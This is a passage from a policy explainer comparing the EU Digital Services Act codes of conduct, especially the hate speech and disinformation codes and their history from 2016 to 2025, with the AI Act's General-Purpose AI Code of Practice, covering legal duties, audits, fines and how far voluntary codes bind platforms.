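# EU codes for online platforms and for general-purpose AI: the DSA codes of conduct and the AI Act Code of Practice compared

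## The two laws and the role of a code

The European Union regulates online platforms and general-purpose AI models under separate laws, and under both, companies can meet some of their legal duties partly by following a voluntary code. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 covers AI, including the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. A DSA code of conduct is a list of measures that companies promise to take against a problem such as disinformation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the AI code) similarly sets out measures for companies that develop AI models. It expands duties that the Act states in a few lines into steps that a company can carry out and an official can check.

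The clearest difference between the two kinds of code is who wrote them. Platforms negotiated the DSA codes and then signed them. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the AI code, in a process with nearly 1,000 participants.

### Why the detail goes into codes

Legislators write broadly when they expect a subject to change faster than they can amend the law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and its proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. Any specific test or safeguard they wrote into it would soon have been out of date. A broad duty also lets companies choose how to meet it, which matters when the same article covers video platforms, online marketplaces and search engines.

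A company with a duty to take "reasonable" measures does not know when it has done enough, and a regulator who thinks it has done too little must build a case on that vague term. Someone has to spell out what the duty requires in practice. *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2024) describes the DSA codes as tools for turning abstract provisions into concrete actions. The codes rest on binding law, which depends on them for practical detail.

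Under this arrangement, called co-regulation, the law sets the duty, and the regulated companies or other outsiders help write the detailed rules for meeting it. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules without a statutory duty to meet, so a company that abandons the rules breaks no law. The EU's platform codes began as self-regulation.

Under the DSA, the Commission, together with national regulators, may issue guidelines recommending measures against specific risks. The Commission writes these guidelines, but it must first consult the public, and companies can comment. With a DSA code, officials only "encourage and facilitate" the drafting, and Griffin concludes from this that private parties must do the writing. A code can also cover a wider range of subjects and participants than guidelines. The DSA provides for codes on transparency in online advertising and on access for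 people with disabilities, a subject on which it has hardly any binding rules. Advertisers, smaller platforms and civil society groups can take part.

Article 56 of the AI Act uses the same phrase, giving officials the task of encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the latest changes marked. Officials may invite AI developers to participate, and independent experts may support the process. The article does not specify who writes a code, so the Commission could appoint outside drafters.

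Harmonised standards come from a different tradition, product safety. A European standards body writes the standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, which means that a company that meets it is taken to meet the legal duties the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

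Machinery is the classic example. EU law requires the maker of an industrial saw to protect workers from the blade, and a technical standard can specify how far from the blade a guard must keep a hand. If the maker builds to the standard, the saw is presumed to comply, and an inspector who still thinks it unsafe has to show why. The maker may use another design, but must then show that it is safe without the benefit of that presumption. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, extends the presumption to machines that contain AI. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to obtain it.

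A DSA code is a benchmark for judging a platform's measures. A company can use the AI code as evidence of compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but neither kind of code creates a presumption of compliance.

### What very large platforms must do

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to very large platforms, meaning platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates these services, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company.

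Article 34 concerns finding risks. In the text of the DSA published by the Council of the EU, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do so at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article has four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
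- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must examine its recommender systems, content moderation, terms of service, advertising and use of data. It must also consider how outsiders could manipulate the service, for instance with fake accounts. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

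Article 35 requires the platform to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to address the risks. It lists eleven examples, including redesigning an interface and verifying users' ages. Another is cooperation with other platforms through codes of conduct, which connects the DSA codes to this duty. The article doesn't specify how many fake accounts a platform may miss or how much fact-checking it should fund, so it leaves a great deal of detail for a code to supply.

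An annual audit under Article 37 covers the platform's statutory duties and any commitments it has made under a DSA code. The platform pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the platform has one month to set out what it will change or justify not following a recommendation.

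### What developers of AI models must do

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies often build it into products of their own. The AI Act calls the company that places a model on the market its provider. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of its online edition of the AI Act, contains four duties for these providers:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
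- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the opt-outs with which rightholders reserve their works;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model presents systemic risk.

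Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic (rule reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). The Commission can also place a model in this class on other grounds. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

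Article 35 of the DSA lists eleven examples of mitigation, while Article 55 of the AI Act lists none. The meaning of "adequate" cybersecurity, or of testing that reflects the state of the art, therefore depends heavily on later documents. This gave the drafters of the AI code considerable influence over what the duty means in practice.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The two laws mean different things by "systemic risk". In the DSA, it is harm arising from a very large platform's service, for example from a video feed that keeps teenagers scrolling through the night. Griffin points out that the DSA doesn't formally define the term and only lists four groups of risks in Article 34. The first annual EU report on these risks covers the addictive pull of social media and its effect on users' mental well-being, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*,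 a summary by the Polish regulator UKE. The EU report also covers counterfeit cosmetics and dangerous toys.

The AI Act does define systemic risk. As quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it. One example is the risk that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Platform risk arises from what happens among the users of one company's service, whereas model risk comes from what the model can do and extends to other companies' products that use it.

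The two meanings can both apply when a platform builds AI into its service. A social network with its own chatbot has to assess the chatbot's effects on users under the DSA, and it may also have duties under the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council decided that AI systems embedded in a very large platform should be assessed first through the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit. The Commission can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

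### Regulators and fines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA's duties for very large platforms and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises those models and ran the drafting of the AI code. It is part of the Commission, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The European Board for Digital Services brings together the national regulators that apply the DSA. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises the Commission on the AI Act, including on whether a code adequately covers the legal duties.

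The DSA allows larger fines than the AI Act. The maximum is 6% of a company's global annual turnover, according to the encyclopedia article *Digital Services Act*. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company is late in complying with the Commission's remedies. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of up to €6 billion under the DSA and €3 billion under the AI Act. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, such as a young AI developer with few sales.

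Both laws impose these fines for breaches of the binding duties. Breaking a commitment in a code is not an offence in itself, though the Commission takes commitments under the AI code into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

### From 2016 to December 2026

The platform codes are older than the DSA, whereas the AI code came after the AI Act and under a deadline in it.

- **May 2016:** Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agree with the Commission on a code against illegal hate speech.
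- **2018:** Platforms and advertisers sign the first version of the Disinformation Code. Its signatories rewrite it in 2022.
- **19 October 2022:** Parliament and the Council adopt the DSA, the date given in the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022). It becomes fully operative in February 2024.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force. Drafting of the AI code starts at the end of September.
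- **13 February 2025:** The Commission issues its opinion that the Disinformation Code meets the conditions for a DSA code. The change takes effect on 1 July, as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) reports.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the AI code, a date recorded in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.
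- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force, as noted in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It removes the Commission's power to give an AI Act code "general validity" across the EU by a formal act.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- **2 December 2026:** A four-month grace period ends for generative AI systems already on the market, whose providers must now mark AI-generated content. The AI Act provides for codes of practice on this duty too.

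When the chairs began work on the AI code, the Commission had eight years of experience with codes that platforms had negotiated for themselves. The question is which weaknesses of those codes the newer design avoids, and which come with any voluntary code, whoever writes it.

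## 2016 to 2022: codes negotiated by the platforms that signed them

The first EU code for online platforms was a short document on illegal hate speech. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most valid reports of such speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary. No law required them to sign, but they had reason to expect legislation if they refused. Barbora Bukovská of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, wrote that the companies acted "under the threat of introducing statutory regulation", and that the process systematically excluded civil society groups. Leibniz-HBI's *Verhaltenskodizes im Fokus des DSA*, a commentary from a German media research institute, quotes both complaints.

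The 2016 code mainly sets out how outsiders report posts and how companies handle the reports. It takes its definition of hate speech from a 2008 EU decision on racism. Griffin points out that it therefore doesn't formally apply to abuse aimed at people for their sexuality, gender or disability.

The Commission checked the results in monitoring rounds of about six weeks. In each round, NGOs and public bodies in the member states reported posts they considered illegal, then recorded whether the company removed each one and how quickly it responded. In the first round, in 2016, companies removed 28% of the reported posts. The rate rose to 59% in 2017 and 70% in the results published in January 2018, and it was still 71% in 2020. It fell to 62.5% in 2021 and rose slightly to 63.6% in 2022.

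Companies also became slower to review reports, assessing 90% within a day in the 2020 results, 81% in 2021 and 64% in 2022. They were still keeping their promise, which was only to review a majority of reports in that time.

The organisations chose which posts to report, and some of those posts may have been lawful, so even a company that made no mistakes would not necessarily have a removal rate of 100%. The rates also do not show how much hate speech users saw. But outsiders gathered the figures using the same method for every company, which made the decline visible, and the next code had no such test.

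### 2018: the platforms hold the pen

Most disinformation is legal. In April 2018 the Commission defined it as verifiably false or misleading information that people spread for money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. The Commission called for a voluntary code rather than a ban, and said it might turn to regulation if the results were unsatisfactory.

In May it convened a forum of two groups. The Working Group, made up of the major platforms and the advertising industry, wrote the code. Media organisations, civil society, fact-checkers and academics sat on the Sounding Board, which could comment on drafts and give an opinion at the end.

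The Working Group produced a first draft in July. Agence Europe's *Code of good practices on disinformation expected for 26 September* (2018) reported that a Commission source called it "not sufficient". On 17 September, nine days before the code was published, the Working Group and the Sounding Board met in Brussels to discuss a new version. The minutes, in the European Commission's *Fourth meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018), list eighteen people: seven from technology companies and their trade association, four from advertising bodies, six from media organisations, and one academic, Ravi Kiran Vatrapu, who spoke for the Sounding Board.

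Commission officials also suggested that platforms disclose the criteria advertisers used to target political ads, and that indicators measure whether the code worked as well as whether companies had carried it out. Vatrapu said the Sounding Board could not support the draft, which had vague commitments, no quantifiable indicators and no mechanism to ensure compliance. Some members also objected on grounds of free expression, asking who would decide what counted as disinformation. Representatives of commercial television, public broadcasters, radio stations and journalists then walked out.

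A week later, *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018) rejected the code. It found "no measurable objectives" and no enforcement tool, and concluded that the code did not qualify as self-regulation. The final text, which the Working Group published on 26 September, was "very similar" to the earlier draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation adopted by multiparty forum despite divisions*.

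The drafters also complained of "considerable pressure" to deliver on a very tight timeline, in the *Statement of the Working Group on the Code of Practice* (2018), published by the brand manufacturers' association AIM. Some observers thought the Commission was really in charge. One critic, P. H. Chase, called the code a "government-initiated 'self-regulatory' instrument".

The Commission controlled whether there would be a code and set its subject and deadline, but it had less control over what went into it. It asked for effectiveness indicators, with the whole Sounding Board's support, but the final code had none. The Working Group submitted the code with a list of best practices that companies already followed, which suggests that it did not want to go far beyond them.

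### What the first year produced

The 2018 code had 15 commitments under five headings: advertising placement, political advertising, fake accounts and other manipulation, tools for users, and support for researchers. Each signatory chose the commitments it considered relevant to its services. Signatories also promised to report on themselves every year and to select an independent organisation to review those reports. They published their first annual reports in October 2019 but never appointed the reviewer.

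ERGA (2020), the group of Europe's national audiovisual regulators, called this a breach of the code. Thirteen of its members had tried to compare the reports from Google, Facebook and Twitter with what they found in their own countries. They questioned fact-checkers, universities and consumer groups, and explored the platforms through ordinary user accounts. The company reports had so few figures for individual countries that there was little to compare. In November 2019 ERGA and the Commission sent the platforms specific questions about each of the thirteen countries and received generic answers. ERGA had also asked twice that year for fuller data on political advertising, but the platforms provided no additional data.

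Regulators learned more by looking at ads during elections. Hungary's regulator examined 816 Facebook ads around the October 2019 local elections and found that some obviously political ads had no political label and were missing from Facebook's public ad library. In Poland, Twitter's ad archive went offline for the two weeks before polling day and returned immediately afterwards. The UK regulator found that Google identified an ad's sponsor to users only by the web address the ad linked to, so one party's ad could appear to come from a rival.

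These samples were small. The Polish team looked at around 80 ads over five days. Nobody could use such checks to calculate what share of political ads went unlabelled, because that required a list of all ads, political or not, which the platforms did not share.

European Commission staff judged the code more favourably. Their *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credited it with the first systems in the EU for disclosing political advertising online. Researchers could see, for example, that Facebook had carried some 444,000 political ads in the EU between March and September 2019, worth about €31.5 million. The *Study for the Assessment of the Implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), which the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA) wrote for the Commission, also concluded that the code had produced positive results.

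Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but platforms reported such actions as global totals, so Commission staff could not tell what effect they had in the EU. On advertising, the staff found that platforms had acted against the "low-hanging fruit" of websites that misrepresent their identity, but could not establish whether platforms had done anything about sites that openly publish disinformation and earn money from ads. Signatories had also promised to define "issue-based advertising", meaning ads on subjects such as migration or climate rather than for a candidate, but only Facebook did so.

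ERGA and the Commission therefore agreed on most of the facts but differed on how far to go in response. ERGA wanted a formal backstop with monitoring and enforcement, and conventional regulation if some platforms still stayed out. TikTok, WhatsApp and Messenger had not signed the code during the period ERGA examined, although TikTok joined in 2020. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the DSA, which would give it binding duties to enforce, and kept the code.

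### The 2021 guidance

In May 2021 the European Commission (2021) published its *Guidance on Strengthening the Code of Practice on Disinformation*. It left the writing to the signatories, but this time it described in detail the code it wanted:

- A signatory should not, in principle, opt out of a commitment relevant to its service, and should justify any such opt-out in public.
- Each signatory should report figures on its own measures, broken down by member state and set out in a common template. Widely used, higher-risk services should do so every six months.
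- Signatories should help develop "structural indicators" of how much disinformation circulates in the EU as a whole, for instance through surveys of what people see online.
- A public website, the Transparency Centre, should show what each company had done.
- A permanent task force, chaired by the Commission, should keep the code up to date.

Many of these requests go back to 2018. Commission officials suggested indicators to the Working Group that September, and those indicators later took up two pages of the guidance.

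The threat behind the request had become much more specific. In 2018 the Commission could only say that it might propose a law. By 2021 it had proposed one, the DSA, with duties to assess and reduce risks and large fines for failing to. In its guidance, the Commission told very large platforms that joining the stronger code would help them prepare for those duties. A company that refused would still have to deal with disinformation under the DSA, and would have had no part in describing adequate measures.

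The rewrite began in June 2021 and took a year. The original signatories invited others to join them, and 34 organisations signed on 16 June 2022, more than twice as many as in 2018. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, as well as fact-checkers such as Maldita and Demagog, campaign groups such as Avaaz and Reporters Without Borders, and companies that sell ratings of news sites or tools against disinformation.

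According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the new code, the signatories contracted two outsiders to facilitate the drafting. One was VVA, the consultancy that had assessed the first code for the Commission. The other was Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University, who acted as "honest broker". Neither had the authority to decide the text. The Commission describes the code as the signatories' work and says it does not endorse it, though it considers that the text as a whole meets the expectations in its guidance.

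### How the 2022 text works

The 2022 code has 44 commitments by the Commission's count, though the code's own website lists 43, and they are divided into 128 measures. A commitment states a goal, and a measure states something a company will do towards it. Most measures come with qualitative reporting elements, service-level indicators, or both. The reporting elements are descriptions, such as an account of a policy or an example of a label, and the indicators are numbers, such as how many accounts a platform removed in each country.

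Signatories join by filling in a subscription document. TikTok's (2025) goes through the code chapter by chapter, from ad placement to monitoring. Under the preamble to *The Code* (Code of Conduct on Disinformation), signatories agree to take on the commitments that are "relevant and pertinent" to their services and to explain why they have left out the rest. The signatories publish this text, which has changed little since 2022. They may later drop a commitment that has stopped being relevant, pertinent or practicable, but must first discuss the change with the task force, whose approval they do not need. They can leave the code altogether by notifying the task force.

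The Commission got its written explanations, but each company still decides which commitments are relevant. The word "practicable" gives companies even more room to opt out, because they can argue that a measure costs too much or no longer suits their product.

Small signatories may adapt measures to their size. Trade associations sign without binding their members, and promise only to tell them about the code and encourage them to join it. An advertising association's signature therefore carries much less commitment than a platform's. This matters because the Commission had partly blamed the absence of advertisers and ad companies for the first code's poor results on advertising.

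The task force includes the signatories, ERGA, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checkers. It meets at least every six months. Its work includes reviewing the commitments, improving the reporting template and developing the structural indicators. The Commission chairs the task force, a permanent role it did not have under the 2018 code, but the companies it regulates are also members and help decide how to measure their own performance.

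Signatories had six months to carry out their commitments and had to deliver their first reports a month later. After that, very large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year. The Commission later recognized the code under the DSA, which added outside audits.

### One commitment, from text to indicator

A finding about political advertising became a commitment, but much of it was lost when it was reduced to a number. In 2019 an expert working for the German media regulators found that the "Paid for by" notice disappeared when a user shared a political ad on Facebook, because Facebook treated the shared copy as an ordinary post. An advertiser could pay to show an ad to a few thousand people, and everyone who received it from a friend would see no sign that it was an ad. The Commission repeated the finding in its 2020 assessment, and its 2021 guidance asked for labels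 that remain when an ad is shared.

In response, companies promise under Commitment 6 of the 2022 code to label political and issue ads clearly as paid content and to keep the labels on when users share the ads, according to a Brookings comparison of the two codes. Under Measure 6.2, one of the commitment's five measures, the label must show who paid for the ad or lead the user easily to that information. For the qualitative reporting element, companies give examples of how they do this. For the service-level indicator, they report figures for each member state, such as how many ads they accepted and labelled and how much the labelled advertisers spent.

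The Hungarian regulator could now get a figure for Hungary, which ERGA had failed to obtain in 2019, but the figure covers only labelled ads. The regulator was concerned about political ads without labels, and a platform that fails to label half its political ads can report the same number as one that labels them all. To tell the two apart, someone outside the company would have to search a sample of all its ads for political ones. The figure also doesn't show whether ads lose their labels when users share them, which was the problem the German expert had found.

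The code's signatories still had no common definition of political and issue advertising. They agreed that the task force would have to settle on one if no legal definition arrived within a year. Until a definition was in place, two platforms could count different things in the figures they reported for Commitment 6.

### Should signatories write the text?

A platform's engineers know things that officials don't, such as which signals give away a network of fake accounts and what the platform's advertising system records about a buyer. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article that reviews the EU's earlier codes, argues that co-regulation helps with the risks of new technology because the regulated companies can take account of the specific product or service. Their knowledge is a good reason to include them in the negotiations but a weaker reason to let them decide the wording, because it also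 helps them choose indicators on which they will do well.

Speed is a stronger argument for negotiated codes. The Working Group wrote the 2018 code in about four months. The DSA took almost two years from proposal to adoption, and more than another year to apply in full. When the pandemic began, the Commission asked signatories for monthly reports on coronavirus disinformation and later shifted the focus to vaccines, without changing any law. The reports were available within months, though they had many of the old faults, including a shortage of national figures. The 2022 rewrite was slower because more parties had to agree on a much longer text.

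Companies are also more likely to sign a voluntary code they helped to write, and a code that no large platform joins achieves nothing. Facebook, Google and Twitter all signed the 2018 code, but they had given themselves commitments so loose that regulators could hardly tell whether they were keeping them. In 2022 the same kind of negotiation produced a far more detailed text. Having more participants probably helped, but the biggest change since 2018 was that the DSA was about to become law. DOT Europe (2022), the platforms' trade association, called the new measures "extensive and ambitious".

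Rules on disinformation also raise a problem that rules on hate speech mostly don't, because they cover legal posts. If officials write them, the state decides which lawful speech people get to see. Having private parties write the code keeps some distance between the state and those decisions. Critics reply that this distance is partly fictional when the Commission requests the code, sets its aims and can fall back on legislation. Griffin questions the legitimacy of informal codes because they can settle contested political questions and still become nearly compulsory for the largest platforms. On this view, the public gets neither a parliamentary debate nor an independent code.

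Complaints about access changed between the two disinformation codes. In 2018 they were about exclusion from the drafting. ARTICLE 19 said the process was not an open, transparent and accountable form of self-regulation, and the Sounding Board could only object. In 2022 fact-checkers and campaign groups negotiated and signed the code alongside the platforms. EDMO welcomed the involvement of so many different actors, though the new code also gave EDMO a seat on the task force.

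Taking part in the negotiations does not make the parties equal. Griffin expects the largest platforms to dominate such negotiations, which are complex and take a lot of staff time. A company with a policy team in Brussels can attend every session for a year, while a fact-checking organisation must take people off their normal work. Some of the new participants also had money at stake, since the code commits platforms to paying fact-checkers fairly. That is a reasonable request, but it makes fact-checkers suppliers to the platforms as well as their critics. Ordinary users had no comparable representative.

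*Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the European technology think tank Interface, says that opaque drafting and uneven participation are still among the main weaknesses of the DSA's voluntary instruments. It adds that the Commission both helps bring about the codes and enforces the law they are meant to support. Companies could also leave a code they had helped draft. Twitter signed the new code in June 2022, and EU officials announced its withdrawal in May 2023.

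## 2022 to 2025: what a platform code counts for under the DSA

When Twitter (now X) left the Disinformation Code in May 2023, the code still had no legal status. The DSA, which had become law seven months earlier, already set out how a code could gain legal status. If the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services find that a code meets the DSA's conditions, the Commission can use it to judge a very large platform's measures. An outside auditor then also checks every year whether the platform keeps its commitments under the code. Joining a code remains voluntary.

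### What the articles provide

Article 45 is the main provision. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission may invite platforms to draw up a code when a significant systemic risk affects several very large platforms. It may also invite smaller platforms, public authorities and civil society groups. The code should have specific objectives, key performance indicators to measure progress towards them, and regular reports to the Commission and national regulators. However, officials need only "aim to ensure" that a code has these features, and a later paragraph refers to the indicators that codes "might contain".

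The Commission and the Board must assess whether a code meets these aims, monitor its results and publish their conclusions. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the two bodies "may invite" them to "take the necessary action". Article 45 provides no other sanction, even if signatories ignore the invitation, and sets no deadline for a response.

Article 35 connects the codes to the binding duty to reduce risks by listing cooperation with other platforms through a code as one example of a risk-reduction measure, in point (h). A platform's response "may include, where applicable" the listed measures, so a platform can cite a code or rely on the other ten examples instead.

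Article 37(1)(b) adds code commitments to the annual audit, so an outside auditor can now report a broken commitment. The platform's own compliance officers must monitor the commitments too. The platform must publish the audit report and its response to any recommendations within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential information. Companies had previously reported on themselves under the disinformation codes, and the signatories of the 2018 code never appointed the independent reviewer they had promised.

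Article 75 applies after the Commission has found that a platform broke one of the duties that apply only to very large platforms. The platform must draw up an action plan, which may include a commitment to join a code, and the Commission takes that commitment into account when it decides whether the plan is sufficient. A code comes closest to having legal force here, because the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments to make the platform carry out the plan.

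Without such a plan, breaking a code commitment does not by itself lead to a fine. Under Articles 73 and 74, the Commission can fine a platform for breaching the DSA's own provisions, an interim order, or commitments that the Commission has made binding by formal decision. A company under investigation offers these binding commitments as a settlement, so that the Commission will close the case. TikTok made some in 2025, according to Compact's article *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A promise in a code becomes binding in this way only if the company also offers it in a settlement.

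### What joining or refusing is worth

The DSA's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, contain more about codes than the articles do. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals do not create duties by themselves. Under recital 103, public oversight of a code should not impair companies' freedom to decide whether to take part. The recital also states that "in certain circumstances", which it does not identify, it is important for very large platforms to help draw up specific codes and adhere to them.

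Recital 104 deals with the consequences of that choice:

- The Commission may consider adherence to a code, and compliance with it, an appropriate measure against a risk.
- Taking part "should not in itself presume compliance" with the DSA.
- If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation "without proper explanations", the Commission could count the refusal against it when deciding whether it broke the law.

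Joining a code therefore gives a platform no safe harbour. A platform that keeps every commitment may still have to defend its measures, whereas a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The DSA creates no such presumption even for the technical standards it encourages under Article 44.

A platform that stays out of a code also takes a risk, but it can reduce that risk by giving a proper explanation. The DSA does not define "proper explanation". A company might argue that a measure does not suit its product, and recital 104 has no test for whether that is good enough.

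Article 35 of the DSA applies the same test to every very large platform, whether or not it has signed a code, and the Commission must find an infringement before it can impose a fine. Some accounts describe a heavier burden on non-signatories. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, an analysis by the pro-democracy group Democracy Reporting International, argues that a platform outside a code must show that its own measures are equally or more effective. Interface similarly writes that non-signatories must prove they meet "equivalent standards". The DSA contains no such requirement. An official may well use the code to judge whether a platform's measures are "effective", and a company with weaker measures would then need to justify them, but the official does not have to use the code in this way.

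### Are the codes binding in practice?

Griffin argues that taking part in DSA codes is "all but inescapable", at least for very large platforms, and calls the DSA's description of codes as voluntary "arguably disingenuous". In Griffin's view, Articles 34 and 35 are so vague that a platform cannot be sure which measures the Commission will accept, so joining a code is perhaps the most straightforward way to show compliance. If a platform refuses an invitation without a good reason, the refusal may count against it. If it signs and then fails to deliver, it may get a negative audit report, which Griffin thinks could also indicate an infringement.

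The Commission can also identify the risk that needs a code and choose whom to invite, and it later decides whether the resulting commitments are enough for Article 35. Griffin notes that participants in the 2022 rewrite of the Disinformation Code generally understood that the Commission would not accept a text that fell short of its expectations.

The articles support part of this. A very large platform that signs a commitment has to assign staff to monitor it and pay an auditor to check it. But if the auditor's opinion is negative, the platform can explain why it is not following the recommendations. To impose a fine, the Commission would still have to show that the platform had broken the DSA itself, for instance because its measures against a risk were inadequate. A platform could break a promise to fund a media literacy campaign and still have adequate measures.

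When X left the Disinformation Code in 2023, Věra Jourová, then the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, acknowledged that the code was voluntary but warned that the Commission would scrutinise X's compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently". Griffin takes this as confirmation that the Commission is open to treating non-compliance with a voluntary code as a violation of Article 35. That reads a lot into the remark, because Jourová threatened closer scrutiny of X's legal duties, which the Commission could apply to any very large platform, and did not claim that leaving was a breach. The code was also not yet a DSA code, and X's duties as a very large platform began only in August 2023.

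The scrutiny followed in December 2023, when the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over whether Community Notes, which users write to correct or add context to posts, worked against the manipulation of information. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its public data. Compact describes this as the Commission's first major fine under the DSA. The DSA's rules on all three apply whether or not a company has signed a code, so the fine was not a penalty for leaving, though leaving may have drawn the Commission's attention to X sooner.

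X also stayed out when the other signatories sought recognition for the Disinformation Code. In February 2025, Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reported that all the major platforms except X had agreed to make their commitments official. But X did sign the revised code on hate speech, so a company can evidently accept one DSA code and refuse another.

### The Commission and the Board recognise two codes

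The first two DSA codes both began before the DSA, and Interface writes that they were "squeezed" into its framework. The hate speech code was integrated first, in January 2025. Platforms now had to review at least two-thirds of hate speech notices within 24 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates code of conduct on countering hate speech*. The old code had required them to review only a majority in that time, though companies reviewed 64% in 2022.

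The larger change was to the annual audit, which would now cover the hate speech commitments. The Commission also repeated the caveat in recital 104 almost word for word and said it would still assess compliance case by case.

The Disinformation Code followed a few weeks later. Its signatories had requested an assessment in October 2024 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). On 13 February 2025 the Commission issued an opinion and the Board published separate conclusions. Both found that the code met the conditions in Article 45(1) and (3), which concern its contribution to applying the DSA, its objectives and indicators, its reporting, and its attention to the interests of everyone affected.

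A code can meet these conditions without having reduced disinformation. The Commission and the Board called on the signatories to implement the "structural indicators" of the code's overall impact. These indicators were still unfinished almost four years after the Commission had requested them.

The Commission and the Board made other recommendations, listed in the Commission's press release, republished by Press Club. They wanted signatories to finish the Rapid Response System, a procedure for elections and crises, so that it covered every national election. They also asked for the data missing from company reports, and for the task force to discuss platforms' commitments in key areas soon. They only encouraged platforms to follow this advice, and recognised the code without waiting for the results.

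In *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), the European Commission said the code would become a "significant and meaningful benchmark for determining DSA compliance" and that "full adherence" to it might count as an appropriate measure against risk. Article 45 does not use the word "benchmark". The Commission's phrase gives the code a more definite role than the article does, but it does not create a presumption that a signatory complies.

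The Commission did not explain what "full adherence" means for a company that signs only part of the code. It could mean keeping every commitment the company has chosen. A platform could then sign ten easy measures, keep them all and claim to meet the benchmark. The preamble to the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* supports a stricter reading, because it treats signing up to "all" relevant and pertinent commitments and measures as a possible way to reduce risk under Article 35. On that reading, a platform that leaves out a relevant chapter does not fully adhere, even if it keeps every commitment it signed. The company makes the first judgement about what is relevant, so a dispute over "full adherence" would soon become a dispute over which commitments are relevant to that company.

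In March 2026, the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports* described the code as a benchmark for very large platforms that "adhere to and comply with its Commitments". This wording drops the word "full" and could fit either reading.

Recognition took effect on 1 July 2025. Apart from technical amendments and minimal changes to the preamble, the text was the same as in 2022. In practice, recognition meant that auditors could now check the commitments. The date aligned the code's audits with the platforms' other DSA audits, as EUbusiness explains. The platforms' first self-reports after recognition covered July to December 2025. In November 2025, Interface pointed out that there was still no standard method for auditing a code.

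### What companies dropped before the audits

Signatories could shorten their lists of commitments before any audit. After the usual discussion with the task force, a company submitted a revised subscription document, which took effect immediately. The Commission and the Board based their assessment on these revised documents, so when they approved the code, they knew which commitments each company had dropped.

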